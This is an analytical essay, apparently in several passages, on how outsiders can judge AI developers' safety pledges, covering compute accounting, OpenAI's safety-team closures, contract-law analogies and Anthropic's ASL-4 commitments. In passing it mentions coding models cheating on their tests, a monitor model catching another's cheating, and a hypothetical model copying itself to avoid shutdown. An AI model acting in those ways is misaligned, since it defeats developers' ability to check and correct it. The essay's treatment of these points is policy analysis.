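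Staff transfers to security are weaker evidence about research than about security. Security staff protect a company's systems and model weights, and the White House commitments list that work separately from research on societal risks. A company could greatly strengthen its security and still neglect the research it promised. Transfer numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people already did the work, how many left during the same period, and how many of those transferred will still be there in a year. A product engineer may also take months to become useful in an unfamiliar field.

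The training delay is a different kind of evidence, since Anthropic is giving up time on its most valuable product. Anthropic named a month for the delay to end but published no test for ending it. When that month arrives, the company can start training without showing that anything has improved, or wait longer without explaining what is missing. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in August, giving a loose condition but no month. According to Constantin, it said its largest planned training run "remains on hold", and it slowed other training to meet "alignment, security and monitoring standards". An observer would need both a month and a condition to know whether a delay had served its purpose.

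### Money

Spending is the hardest of the four measures to see, even though a promise to "invest" sounds like a promise about money. Epoch AI breaks down the operating expenses of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch AI couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic buys most of that compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. Because it decides later how to use the chips, it may have no safety budget to report when it pays for them, even if it were willing to disclose one. An auditor who wanted to know how much of the spending went to safety would have to check the compute logs.

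Staff costs can also mislead because Epoch AI's totals include pay in company stock. If the stock becomes more valuable, the reported cost of new awards to a safety team can rise even though the team has hired nobody.

### Publications

Publications are the only one of the four measures that anyone can count. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then estimated how the safety share had changed at each company.

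The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic it fell steadily, which surprised Finke given the company's reputation. Readers soon pointed out that this was likely because Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, and Finke's program had collected only the main research page. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. The decline may still be partly real, but this count isn't enough to show it.

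Another reader objected that the leading developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Safety papers are less commercially sensitive, so they make up a larger share of the research companies publish than of the research they do. But Google DeepMind's safety share is biased downward, because the company also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models. Finke also gave every publication the same weight, whether it took a week or a year.

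Counts for the whole field are more reliable but don't show what any one company did. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to help analyse 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). This growth raises expectations for companies, because one whose safety output stayed flat over those years would have fallen behind its field and couldn't easily argue that there was nothing worth researching.

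The count also depends heavily on which papers are classed as safety research. Silva's safety category covers research on controlling, understanding and securing highly capable systems. Each paper could belong to only one category, and Silva put work on discrimination and privacy under ethics. The White House research pledge names bias, discrimination and privacy, so a count based on the pledge would have to include many papers that Silva classed as ethics.

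### Research that improves both safety and capability

All four measures require somebody to decide what counts as safety research, and a lot of work is hard to classify. For example, stopping a coding model from cheating on its tests makes it more trustworthy, but also makes it a better product, because customers want code that works. Research on how models reach decisions can expose dangerous behaviour and also help engineers fix weaknesses that limit a model's performance.

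How a company counts work that serves both safety and capabilities can change its measured safety share more than a real change in effort would. In this example, Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, has 100 units of research compute. It uses 6 on pure safety research, 10 on work that serves both purposes and 84 on making models more capable. Its safety share is 6% if it leaves out the mixed work, 11% if it counts half and 16% if it counts all of it. Larkfield could announce that it had more than doubled its safety research just by switching from the first method to the last.

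In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work will improve capabilities. They want a rule that limits the compute companies use to make AI more powerful, so they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than let a company continue capabilities research under a new label. How the rule treats work that uses very little compute also matters little for their purpose.

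That is sensible for a slowdown but can be unfair to a company accused of neglecting a research pledge. A team might do excellent safety research that also improves products or needs few chips, and the figures would leave out most of its effort. A narrow count such as Anthropic's is therefore best read as a minimum. Its advantage is that a company can't raise the number by labeling product work as safety research, provided somebody checks the labels.

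### Dean and Larsen's accounting method

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for checking them. Its four-step method is meant to let outsiders confirm that a company has shifted compute away from making models more powerful.

First, the company logs all its computing work in one database and measures it in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry for research records who owns the job, when it ran, which chips it used, and what code and data went into it. The entry also links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so an auditor can trace the chain of work.

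Second, the company classifies the work. It converts different kinds of chip into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs, and any work with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

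| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

Third, the company discloses the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, lists possible mistakes and estimates its error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies maintain under SB 53, a California AI law, and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

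Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies would have reasons to game the figures, and they don't think the basic method would be reliable under those incentives. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

An error of that size would be tolerable for checking whether capabilities research has fallen from 64% of compute to 20%, but it is much more of a problem for safety research. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the whole 4% in the example, and a company could stop all such research without the audit reliably detecting it. Research with "minimal effect on capabilities" is also not necessarily safety research. The random sample of projects may be more useful than the percentages for judging a research pledge, because readers could see what the company was working on and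 decide whether it resembled what was promised.

### Effort when AI does the research

Headcount becomes less informative as AI takes over research tasks, since ten people directing thousands of agents may get more done than a hundred people working alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following this change. Several would help to judge a research pledge:

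- the number and seniority of researchers;
- how researchers divide their time, recorded by tracking software;
- how a company distributes compute among its research activities;
- compute spending as a share of all R&D spending;
- surveys of how much AI speeds up safety teams compared with other teams.

The last one addresses a weakness in every measure of inputs. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because it is harder to tell whether safety has improved. A company could then keep its safety share of staff and compute constant for years while the research fell further behind the models it was meant to make safe. The company wouldn't have broken a pledge about inputs, but the public would be less protected than people would assume from the steady numbers.

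Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily report headcount, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending. For more sensitive figures, including compute, they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly releasing only totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry total can't show whether one company has neglected its pledge, so the government would have to examine each company's figures itself or let an auditor do so.

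### Which measures could show neglect

Of the available measures, the amount of compute used for safety research comes closest to showing neglect, provided a company reports it regularly and keeps the same definitions. A single figure such as 6% shows only that Anthropic was doing some safety research that week. If both the share and the absolute amount of compute used for safety research fell for a year while the company's total compute grew, that would be hard to reconcile with a promise to prioritise the research. A fall in the share alone would justify asking the company about it, but not yet accusing it of neglect.

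Refused requests for compute, like those Fortune's sources described at OpenAI, are more revealing than low use, but none of these proposals would have companies report them. A company could publish how much compute its safety teams requested and received without revealing what they were studying.

Staff moves are useful evidence when it is known where people came from, where they went, and whether the company replaced them. Publications are weaker evidence, because a company that stops publishing safety research may have abandoned the work or started keeping it secret. A halt in publication is therefore a reason to ask the company for an explanation. Spending can't show much until companies report safety spending separately.

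If a company never did much safety research, critics would have to compare it with its peers rather than with its own past. So far, about the only compute figure they could use is Anthropic's, for a single week.

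## Whether closing a safety team shows that a pledge was abandoned

Outsiders rarely see how much a company spends on safety research, but they usually hear when it closes a safety team. OpenAI closed three teams concerned with safety or its mission between May 2024 and February 2026, and Meta and Microsoft each closed one in 2023. If a closure shows that a company has abandoned an open-ended pledge, critics don't have to wait for a due date that may never come.

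### Breaking a promise before it falls due

Under contract law, a promisor who makes clear in advance that it won't perform commits an anticipatory breach, and the other side can sue at once. Section 250 of the Restatement, which New York's highest court quoted in *Norcon Power Partners, L.P. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1998), covers a promisor that says it will commit a serious breach or takes a voluntary step that leaves it "unable or apparently unable to perform". For sales of goods, the official comment to UCC section 2-610 also includes an action that shows "a clear determination not to continue".

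English lawyers call a refusal of this kind renunciation. In 1957 Mr Justice Devlin asked whether a reasonable person would conclude from the promisor's actions that it did not intend to keep its side of the contract. The High Court's *Geden Operations Ltd v Dry Bulk Handy Holdings Inc* (2014) shows how demanding that test is. A customer hired a cargo ship for about three years, with the right to send it through the Gulf of Aden, where pirates operated. The supplier, which was itself hiring the ship, insisted that each such voyage needed permission. The customer cancelled, and arbitrators ordered it to pay more than $6.5 million for cancelling wrongly. The judge upheld their decision because the supplier had made its performance uncertain but hadn't refused to perform. He said the law lets people act before a breach only when the breach is inevitable or the promisor has clearly conveyed that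 it intends one.

A promisor can convey that intention gradually. Mondaq (2010) describes a ruling by Mr Justice Flaux that a court may consider words and acts together, even if none of them would be enough alone to show the intention.

These rules matter most for a promise with no due date, because lateness is hard to prove. But the missing date can also make repudiation harder to prove. In a 2018 New York case, a firm that had agreed to look for deals for a reinsurer sold its assets and stopped doing business. The agreement didn't say how long the firm had to keep looking, so the court couldn't decide without a trial whether the firm had repudiated it. An AI company could similarly argue that it never promised to keep a safety team open for any particular period.

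Two American disputes are closer to the closure of a safety team. *EPAC Tech., Inc. v John Wiley & Sons, Inc* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2024) concerned a printer, EPAC, that had agreed to produce Wiley's textbooks for five years, mainly at a plant in Edison, New Jersey. After two years, EPAC sold the plant's printing system to another company, which continued printing Wiley's books. EPAC later sued Wiley for ordering too little and argued that it could have done the work at its other plants. It lost because the contract specified the Edison system, which EPAC had sold.

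In *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975), the Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result. The Johnstons had promised to breed their stallion, Fleet Nasrullah, with two of Taylor's mares in 1966. They sold the horse for $1 million and told Taylor he was "released" from his reservations. That was a repudiation, but after Taylor's lawyer objected, they withdrew it by arranging for the breeding to take place in Kentucky. The stallion's new shareholders had priority there, and Taylor's agent kept failing to get a date. Taylor gave up in June and used another stallion. The trial judge thought the Johnstons were giving him "the runaround". The Supreme Court found no second repudiation, because the horse was still available and the breeding season hadn't ended.

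A company that closes a safety team and assigns its work elsewhere looks more like the Johnstons than like EPAC, unless it promised to keep that particular team. But Taylor could have sued once the season ended, and an undated pledge has no such deadline. It therefore seems fair for people waiting on one to treat repeated low priority as stronger evidence of abandonment than the California court did.

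### The five closures

Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined its Superalignment team when it started in July 2023, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Kahn reported that after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it was making the change to integrate the work more deeply with its other research, and that this had begun some weeks earlier (Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024)). It told Bloomberg that the integration would help it achieve its safety objectives, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024).

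Leike's first public statement, on 15 May, was just "I resigned", and he explained why two days later (Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He thought it should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had struggled to get compute, and he wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024)).

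Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day. They thanked Leike and pointed to OpenAI's work on releasing GPT-4 safely and to its Preparedness Framework. They promised to continue "safety research targeting different timescales", and said they would accept release delays if a model took longer to meet their safety bar. They didn't mention the Superalignment team, the 20% pledge or who would take over the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the full reply in *OpenAI* and found nothing new in it. Kahn understood the reply to favour testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones, which would be a shift away from the problem the 20% pledge was meant to address.

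The next team to close, in October 2024, was OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. It studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage described his role as advising OpenAI's executives and board. When he resigned, the company moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji (Quartz), and the other members were "distributed among other teams", according to Brundage (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

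In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described its job as communicating that mission to the public and to staff. Despite its name, the team had not taken over from Superalignment. Closing it is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept any promise to do technical research.

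The two earlier closures were at larger companies. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. This can't show that Microsoft abandoned the White House commitments, because it didn't sign them until July. Meta also signed in July, then broke up its Responsible AI team in November and moved most of its members to generative AI products, so critics can at least ask what happened to the research it had just promised to prioritise.

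### Dedicated teams and scattered ones

Critics argue that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a voice in decisions, Axios reported. Once the team's members are scattered, each works for a manager who has other goals. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the Superalignment team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The refused compute requests, the loss of both leaders and the closure might each have an innocent explanation. But they all came less than a year into a four-year project that OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet", and together they look more like evidence that the company had abandoned its pledge.

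The companies say that safety work should happen throughout the business instead of in a separate team. Google and Meta have defended their own reorganisations this way. Several AI safety experts outside the companies told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who work alongside the people training a new model may also learn about its problems sooner. OpenAI had also written in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute.

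This argument is more convincing for research that improves current products, because product teams have their own reasons to want it, than for superintelligence alignment. A company can sell a chatbot this year without a method for controlling a system much smarter than people, so product teams are likely to set that work aside when a deadline approaches.

The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up later in May did not replace the closed team. Its job was to make recommendations about safety and security decisions, not to do research, although Fortune (2024) described it as having the same charge as the team. The Information reported that its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board.

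### What happened to the Superalignment work

OpenAI named another co-founder, John Schulman, to take over responsibility for the team's work, according to Website Planet. This is good evidence of reorganisation, because a senior researcher was now accountable for the work. But Schulman had left by late August, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), so the arrangement lasted only about three months.

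The budget is harder to check, because OpenAI has not published an account of the compute it promised.

Evidence about the staff is mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. He also said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His count covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 stayed. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and he gave no figure for new hires. His count suggests that the effort shrank, but 16 people are enough to keep a research programme going.

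OpenAI's best evidence that it did not abandon its pledge is the research it has published since closing the Superalignment team. By Finke's count, the share of safety work in its publications rose up to 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published experiments in which one model read another's written reasoning to catch it cheating. They suggested that the method could help people oversee superhuman systems, which is close to the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve. A TechCrunch report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), quotes a company blog on alignment research, where OpenAI says it wants AI systems to "remain controllable, auditable, and aligned with human values". The report also mentions a job advertisement for an Alignment team that studies how to make AI follow human intentions, including in high-stakes situations.

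The blog's aims and the job advertisement show what OpenAI wants to do, so they are weaker evidence than finished research. But a paper from the summer of 2024 might report work done before the closure, because Leike wrote when he left that his team had more results "coming out soon". Studies that began later are better evidence, and by 2026 OpenAI's continuing output is hard to attribute to work the old team had already done. That output is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't abandon alignment research, though it can't show whether the company gave that research the promised compute.

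### Tests for telling reorganisation from abandonment

These cases suggest five questions to ask when a company closes a safety team:

- Did the company promise to keep the team, or only to do the work?
- Has it put a named person in charge of the work, with control over staff and compute?
- Are the people it moved still working on the same problem?
- Has it started new research on that problem since the closure?
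- What does it say, when asked, about its plans to keep the pledge?

The last question comes from the Norcon case. Niagara Mohawk, a utility, had a 25-year contract to buy electricity from a power producer, and calculated that the producer would come to owe it more than $610 million. Repayment was still years away, and it wasn't clear that the producer could ever repay this much. Niagara Mohawk might commit a breach itself if it cancelled too early, but might not recover its losses if it kept performing. New York's highest court let it demand assurance that the producer would pay, extending a right that had mostly applied to sales of goods. Critics who accuse an AI company too soon risk being wrong, even if they don't risk millions, so it makes sense for them to ask first too.

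OpenAI never promised to keep the Superalignment work in one team, whereas EPAC did promise to use the Edison plant. OpenAI named a new leader for the work, who soon left. Some of the staff continued similar work, and new research has appeared. OpenAI also told the senators that the pledge still stood, though Altman restated it more broadly.

On these facts, the closure shows that OpenAI abandoned the plan it had announced, a concentrated four-year effort under two senior researchers, but not that it abandoned research on the problem. The public had good reason to value that plan. By May 2024, someone who had believed in July 2023 that a well-supplied team would spend four years on superintelligence would have been badly misled, even though the 20% pledge was not yet due.

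Only some of the AGI Readiness team's work appears to have ended. Its economic researchers moved together to a named head whose job covered their subject, which is an ordinary reorganisation. OpenAI split up the rest of the team, and the role of advising its leaders on readiness appears to have ended when Brundage left. One policy researcher who later resigned told colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place at the company for that kind of work.

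But it is hard to identify a pledge that OpenAI broke by ending it. The 20% pledge was for a technical problem, and the White House commitments don't require anyone to advise a company's board about AGI. The closest promise was to prioritise research on societal risks, which OpenAI could keep by doing other research. A company can end valuable safety work without abandoning a pledge if the pledge never covered that work.

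### Departures in 2026

More of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; and Achiam. Achiam's departure weakens any claim that the Mission Alignment team's work continued through its former leader. These departures also make it more important for OpenAI to show who now has the authority to get resources for safety research, as Sutskever once did.

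The departures alone don't show why people left or whether OpenAI replaced them. The 2024 departures had different causes. Of the seven safety researchers whom Mowshowitz listed as leaving within six months, Kokotajlo had lost confidence in the company, and OpenAI had fired two others for allegedly leaking information. Another, William Saunders, declined to give a reason. Former employees' silence was also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened to cancel their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause and promised to change the paperwork.

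In 2026, Axios also reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models because of safety concerns, and listed the departures in the same report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left without the pause. The pause doesn't fulfil a promise to do research, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI had given up on safety altogether. Critics would have a stronger case if those who left described specific refusals that others could confirm, as Leike and Kahn's sources did in 2024, or if OpenAI left their posts empty for many months.

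## Promising to define the next safety level before it is needed

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The deadline in a trigger pledge like this one is an event rather than a date, so observers don't have to judge how much time is reasonable, but they must know who declares that the event has happened and what the company must have ready by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protections, and people began disputing the same day whether it had kept the promise.

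### What the 2023 policy promised

Anthropic promised in one place to define ASL-4 and in another only to define evaluations for it. In the fullest version, listed among the security measures for ASL-3, the company promised "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". Warning-sign evaluations are tests meant to show that a model is close to becoming dangerous, so that the company has time to act.

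By ASL-3, Anthropic probably owed a description of ASL-4 capabilities and tests for them, but not yet the safeguards. The promise to define ASL-4 does seem to cover safeguards, because Anthropic wrote in the same sentence that it was defining ASL-3 "now", and its ASL-3 section included security and release requirements alongside the dangerous capabilities. But the narrower versions of the promise leave safeguards out, and the company's promise to pause training near an undefined level suggests that it expected to write the safeguards later.

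Judging by Anthropic's own ASL-3 section, the definition of a safety level could be precise about one danger and loose about another. For models that could act on their own, Anthropic gave five sample tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. For biological weapons, the company was still developing a test with outside experts.

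Anthropic also published an early guess at how it would define ASL-4. One possible criterion was that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. This guess can't count as the promised definition, because the company warned that the final version would probably be very different.

### Two revisions before the trigger

Anthropic changed the promise twice before it fell due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a full rewrite from that October, used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards and introduced separate "capability thresholds" to determine when the company needed them. The revised promise was to add thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy, which Anthropic said it was working on, and to assess any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it.

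However, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance. Instead, it would argue case by case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its March 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

In that March edition, Anthropic added thresholds beyond ASL-3, which partly fulfilled the 2023 promise, but it also withdrew the promise. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It argued that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

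This is a decent argument against numbered levels, because a model might be close to one danger and far from another. But it is a weak argument for dropping the tests, since Anthropic had just written a threshold for advanced weapons development and could have published a warning-sign test for that threshold alone. The company's other argument, that good tests go out of date quickly, is stronger, although a company can replace a published test later.

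### The policy when Claude Opus 4 came out

According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic described the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". In internal tests, the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. The company hadn't established that the model needed the protections, but it couldn't clearly rule that out.

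Arguing that the trigger had never occurred would have been a weak defense for Anthropic, because its policy by then required it to act as though a model had passed a threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise. A company that chooses its safeguards as though an event has happened can't easily deny the event when someone asks about the definition it owed.

The edition in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 14 May. It contained two thresholds that Anthropic linked to ASL-4 safeguards:

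- **CBRN-4** (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic explained this as helping people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.
- **AI R&D-5** covered models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

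The numbering is confusing because the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals.

Anthropic named an early checkpoint for the research thresholds: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model fell short, the company would treat both research thresholds as ruled out. This checkpoint was close to a warning sign, though the policy didn't list the tasks or set a pass mark. The policy had no similar checkpoint for CBRN-4. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 safeguard standards but left the details to "a future update".

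| Part of an ASL-4 definition | Owed under the 2023 text? | In the May 2025 policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes, for weapons and AI research |
| Warning-sign tests | Yes | A checkpoint for AI research, nothing for weapons |
| Safeguards | Only on the broad reading | Mostly left for later |

### Judging Anthropic by the old text and the new

Obsolete accused Anthropic of releasing an ASL-3 model without first defining ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the company had also promised warning-sign evaluations. It updated the article to explain that Anthropic's website linked to a marked-up comparison of the policy's versions, which did discuss the change. A reader also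 pointed out the changelog entry.

Anthropic was right about the thresholds. Its reply about the October rewrite was less accurate, because that version still included a promise to add ASL-4 thresholds. The company withdrew the general commitment in March 2025, less than two months before the release.

Anthropic recorded the change in its own policy and gave a reason, so Obsolete's word "quietly" is too strong. But in its web page summary of each version, Anthropic called the March changes "minor updates" and listed the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider them. It didn't mention there that it had dropped the old commitment.

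Under the 2023 text, Anthropic kept part of the promise and broke part of it. It described the dangerous capabilities but published no warning-sign test for weapons. It may also have been late with the thresholds. The stricter wording required them before Anthropic continued training a model that had set off the ASL-3 tests, and outsiders don't know when Opus 4 reached that point.

Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, so it did assess the model against the higher thresholds. That assessment has some value, but a company that chooses its tests after building a model could choose ones the model will pass. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but publishing the tests in advance would have removed the doubt.

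Anthropic appears to have complied with the May 2025 text. It had to add any thresholds for which ASL-3 safeguards would be too weak, and to check that the model was well below them. It also had to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. If Anthropic was right that Opus 4 hadn't reached such a threshold, that last requirement didn't yet apply. Under the policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement.

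Deciding which text should count is harder. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company recorded it before acting on it. It did record this one. But it said in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level, and cancelling the promise to define one is a different kind of change. A company can withdraw from an open-ended pledge, as from a contract with no end date, if it gives reasonable notice. A changelog entry less than two months before the release is short notice, especially since only Anthropic could know how close the trigger was. "Breach" is probably too strong a word, but Anthropic didn't do what it had led people to expect.

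### Why version 3.0 dropped the higher levels

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used ASLs only to describe protections the company already had. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid", and said it couldn't yet give highly specific detail about future tests or safeguards. It now preferred to set out the arguments a developer should have to make, such as a strong case that a state-backed team couldn't use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. The rewrite also ended Anthropic's implied promise to pause and introduced a roadmap of safety goals.

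Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that references to the ASL-4 standards had disappeared, "though these standards were never clearly defined". This makes it difficult to list what Anthropic gave up. One exception is protection against states stealing model weights, which Anthropic had linked to ASL-4 and now only recommends for the whole industry. For advanced chemical and biological weapons, it now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of its models. If Anthropic had defined ASL-4 in 2025, anyone could compare these planned protections with that standard.

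Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. The judgement was also getting harder. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risks. That is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous trigger, because the company did much of the safety work without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

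Anthropic mainly justified version 3.0 by arguing that if it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals didn't, less careful developers might take the lead. This could justify delaying expensive security, but it doesn't explain the missing ASL-4 definition, since writing a definition slows a company down very little.

Uncertainty is a better explanation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that setting sensible, crisp thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard. He thought it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than after governments had written such thresholds into law. But Anthropic had already allowed for uncertainty in 2023, when it put off defining ASL-4 until it knew more. By May 2025 it was treating one of its models as ASL-3 and had that model's test results, so uncertainty had become a weaker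 excuse.

Critics mostly objected to how firm the promise had once sounded. thezvi reprints an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, told a critic that Anthropic had committed to set the conditions for stopping beyond ASL-3 before it reached that level. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Thomas largely agreed that he and other employees had made the early commitments sound too firm.

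Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The original warning was narrower. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 text allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

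### How complete a definition has to be

The trigger did make it clear when to judge Anthropic's promise. In May 2025 anyone could check the policy against the promise, which nobody can yet do for the total in OpenAI's 20% pledge. Version 3.0 of the policy makes such a clear time to check less likely. According to thezvi, Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

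The 2023 promise set no minimum standard for a definition, so Anthropic could point to its thresholds and Obsolete could reply that they weren't enough. A practical test is whether an outsider could use the definition to tell when a model has reached the next level and what the company must then do. AI R&D-5 does fairly well on the first part because it includes a rate of progress. CBRN-4 does worse because Anthropic didn't explain how to measure whether a team had come close to world-class ability. Neither had a full set of safeguards, so an outsider couldn't have checked whether the company was ready.

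An incomplete definition also makes Anthropic's replacement pledge harder to keep. The company promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. Without a warning-sign test for CBRN-4, the company might find out that a model had passed that threshold only after training it, when the description would already be overdue.

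## Whether progress in safety research can be promised by a date

Anthropic tied its ASL-4 promise to an event, so it never had to forecast when its research would be ready. Two other targets set dates for scientific results. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core of superintelligence alignment, and in 2025 Dario Amodei set Anthropic a 2027 goal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both dates are now close enough that the goals can be compared with what researchers have achieved.

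### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI worded its target in two ways. At the start of its July 2023 announcement, it said it was starting the Superalignment team "to solve this problem within four years". Further down, it described the goal as solving "the core technical challenges", which is narrower, since a company could solve those and still have years of work left. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", but it was optimistic because some ideas had done well in early experiments and researchers could already study many of the problems on existing models.

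In a footnote, OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include persuading machine learning and AI safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had done so. This is a real success criterion, and it leaves the judgement to outsiders, which almost none of the other pledges do. But it is imprecise, because researchers don't vote on such things and OpenAI didn't say how many of them it would have to convince.

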